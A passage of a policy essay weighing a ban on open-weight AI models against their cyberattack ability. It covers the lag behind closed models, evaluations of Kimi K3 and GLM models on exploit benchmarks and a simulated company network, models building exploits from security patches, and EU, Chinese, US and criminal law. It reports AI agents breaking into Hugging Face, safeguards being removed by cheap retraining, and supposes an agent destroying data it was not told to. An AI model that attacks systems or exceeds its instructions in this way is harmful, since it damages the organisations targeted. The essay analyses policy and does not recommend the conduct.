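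| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because some developers train their models towards the public ones. A company's network that a hostile operator attacks is more like a private benchmark, since no developer has trained a model on it. The lag for attacks may therefore be towards the longer end of these estimates. All of the estimates are measured from when a closed model becomes public, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

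### What the Kimi K3 evaluation found

The British and American testers found that K3 trailed the leading US models in hacking by much more than its general reputation suggested. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test mentioned earlier, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

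UK AISI and CAISI also ran K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best closed models.

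That single success matters more to a small business than the average does. If K3 had a 10% chance of taking over each poorly defended network, an operator who tried 20 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). AISI estimated that one full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so price would hardly limit the number of attempts, even with a more expensive model. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody defended it and alerts had no consequences. One success in ten attempts is also too few to establish the rate. Still, the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

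Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the evaluation. On ExploitBench, it trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested, according to Axios. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat both models there. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest open models were catching up quickly. A finding that open models are well behind is therefore a poor basis for a policy meant to last several years.

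### Does the lag give defenders enough time?

The main argument for withholding weights is that it would give defenders more time to prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Publishing open weights later would lengthen that window.

Early access to a more capable model can help a well-prepared defender fix security bugs much faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April 2026 after getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla credits its own improved methods as well as the better models.

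A security fix protects people only after they install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, because some users are slow to update. But AI has made it much easier for attackers to learn from the fix itself. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that gave a limited user account full control of the machine.

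Open models can now do some of this too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from public Firefox fixes that users had not yet received, covering six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The lag between open and closed models did not protect users from attacks on these flaws, because an attacker needed only an open model and the published fix.

Suppose, for illustration, that a software company takes one month to find and fix a flaw using the best closed model, and its slower customers take another four months to install the fix, for a total of five months. A lag of six or seven months would leave a month or two to spare. A four-month lag would be a month too short, and K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would be about three months too short. Some hospital equipment and industrial machinery goes unpatched for years, so no realistic lag would protect it.

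The lag therefore probably helps large software companies a lot, their customers somewhat less, and organisations with old or neglected systems hardly at all. Also, early access to a closed model helps only the defenders who get it.

If the open-weight developers agreed to wait six months before publishing each model, the hacking lag would roughly double, from six to seven months to about a year. That would give many customers who are slow to update time to do so. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the lag by only about 7%.

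### The case for withholding weights

The main reason for a ban is that a developer can't withdraw published weights or repair their safeguards. AISI describes the risk from dangerous open models as "persistent and irreversible" for this reason, but it doesn't call for a ban.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that defenders can't adapt as fast as attackers, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

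A developer can later publish weights it withheld unnecessarily, but it can't take back published weights that turn out to be dangerous. This asymmetry justifies more caution at release than the expected harm alone would suggest. It doesn't justify withholding everything, because people lose the benefits of a model while it is withheld, and some models would never be released.

The argument for withholding is strongest for models that could help make biological weapons, but the estimates above give little idea of how much time withholding those models would gain. AISI warns that its hacking results don't show how open models compare in other fields.

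### The case for openness

People who favour open weights often start with the value of owning a model. In *The State of Open Source AI*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives the examples of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a network connection. He argues that none of them needed permission or could have rented such a tool, and that owning it is "the whole idea."

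Ordinary businesses also benefit from not depending on a few companies, because the supplier of a hosted model can raise the price, change the model or close the account. AISI accepts that open weights give users a model that a supplier can't withdraw, and let them keep their data private. They also cost less. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $6.12 per task for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers benefit too, since some safety experiments require direct access to the weights.

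The defensive argument for open weights is that capable models let more people find and repair flaws. Moonshot says open weights help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. Z.ai said when announcing GLM-5.3 that an open world "must also have an open shield". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more, and his company used an open model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Papadatos considers this argument overstated.

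Many of these benefits don't require the most capable open weights. Restricting only the few strongest models wouldn't affect a cassava app small enough to run on a phone, and most businesses could probably manage with a model six months older. Defence is the exception, because security teams want a model at least as good as the attacker's. They could get one through a service, but only if the provider had approved them in advance.

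In the longer term, withholding open weights can also concentrate power, which a price comparison doesn't measure. If only three or four companies may run the best models, they decide who gets access and on what terms, and governments can pressure them. Restricting a few dangerous models for a limited time would add little to that power, but permanently restricting every model near the leading edge would add a lot. I think supporters of a permanent restriction should have to show why temporary delays are not enough.

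### Who would have to agree?

The country that leads in open weights has the most control over their release. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four important open releases for 2026, all of them Chinese models. By Raschka's figures, if the United States alone had banned publication this year, K3.1 Pro would still have been available and the lag would have stayed at 93 days. If Chinese developers alone had kept their best models private, Ergo might have been the best open model, and the lag would have been up to 177 days.

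Withholding would therefore need China to take part, and probably the United States too, because American developers could otherwise fill the gap within months. The two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese officials had also discussed with companies such as Alibaba and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it.

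Neither government has committed to withholding weights, and their motives differ. China has a commercial interest in foreign customers adopting its models, and each country might suspect the other of using safety arguments to slow it down. Other countries could publish models too, although few companies can afford to train one nearly as capable as the best.

Even if developers kept to it, an agreement to withhold the most capable open weights would only delay public access to that level of ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of ability, so more would have to join the agreement.

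### Leaks and possession

Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023, Meta gave access to its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Developers of closed models now guard their weights much more carefully, but the weights are also far more valuable to thieves. An agreement not to publish therefore depends on security at every company that has a dangerous model.

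A government could go further and ban people from possessing certain weights, but this would be very difficult to enforce. Even a 3-trillion-parameter model, once compressed, fits on one ordinary hard drive. Pirated films remain easy to find after decades of enforcement, and images of child sexual abuse still circulate despite severe penalties and serious police efforts.

To find nearly every copy, a government would have to search private computers or monitor what people do on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of such monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously. Few people would accept that to stop computer crime. It would also give governments a power they could easily abuse against journalists and political opponents.

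A ban on publishing needs much less surveillance than a ban on possession. The developers of the most capable models are known companies with large data centres, which regulators can inspect without searching anyone's home. The ban would not affect models that people have already downloaded, but it could keep later ones private. Sites that share weights could also remove leaked copies, which would at least make them harder for casual users to find.

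### Where the law stands

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft is part of a wider revision that adds 14 technologies to a prohibited list and 26 to a restricted one, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find flaws. The ministry said these controls were partly meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure.

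But the draft would still allow many open-weight releases. AsiaOne reports that the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exclude technology that developers have already made public. It also excludes foreign access through online services. Its effect on open weights would depend largely on whether officials treat a general coding model that is good at finding flaws as a restricted tool. Consultation closed on 15 November. Even if the ministry adopts the draft unchanged, it would not cover an operator abroad running weights that are already public.

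The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already covers some open models. It excuses developers from certain paperwork if they publish a model under a free and open licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

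The threshold misses some important open models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, both roughly half the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but designation isn't automatic. Some of the duties also fit open weights poorly, since a developer can report an incident but can't withdraw the copies that caused it.

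Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The $260 retraining job priced earlier uses about one fifty-thousandth, far below that threshold. The Act separately prohibits using AI to manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm. That might cover an operator whose agent runs scams, although fraud was already a crime.

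Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

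The bill was written with accidents in mind. According to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, it lets the department intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. A hostile operator's attack could fit that definition, because the developer of an open model usually doesn't intend anyone to attack a hospital with it. But the department would send its order to the developer, who can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. If the developer's duty applied to every copy, the bill would in effect ban releasing the weights of the systems it covers.

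| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Does it reach a person running downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's export controls | Draft; consultation closed | Exporters of listed technologies | No, if the weights are already public |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | In force | Developers of the largest models | Not unless the person retrains a model on an enormous scale |
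| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Developers of the most powerful systems | No |
| Ordinary criminal law | In force | Everyone | Yes, if the person commits or attempts a crime |

Rules for cloud customers could also help identify some operators, but only those who rent their machines.

### What criminal law already covers

A hostile operator who uses an agent to break into a computer commits the same crime as one who types the commands by hand. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 both prohibit unauthorised access, whatever software the intruder uses. Laws against fraud, extortion and stalking apply in the same way. Many countries have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that requires them to outlaw computer crime and help one another investigate it.

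An operator can't easily escape liability by blaming the agent. Somebody who tells an agent to break into hundreds of organisations has shown intent, even if the agent chooses the order of attack. Cases are harder when the agent does damage the operator didn't ask for, such as deleting a database it was supposed to encrypt. The operator may still be guilty, because American and British law both cover some reckless damage by intruders, but prosecutors would have to show what the operator knew about how the agent tends to behave.

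Criminal law is usually of little use before an attack. Downloading an abliterated model isn't a crime in most places, and many people do it out of curiosity or to test their own systems. British law does make it an offence to obtain a tool intending to use it for hacking. Police who found an agent's instructions and a list of targets could use that offence before anyone was harmed, though they would first need a reason to look at the computer.

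New offences aimed at hostile operators would add little, since nearly everything they do to victims is already illegal. The harder problem is finding the operators and then persuading the countries where they live to cooperate.
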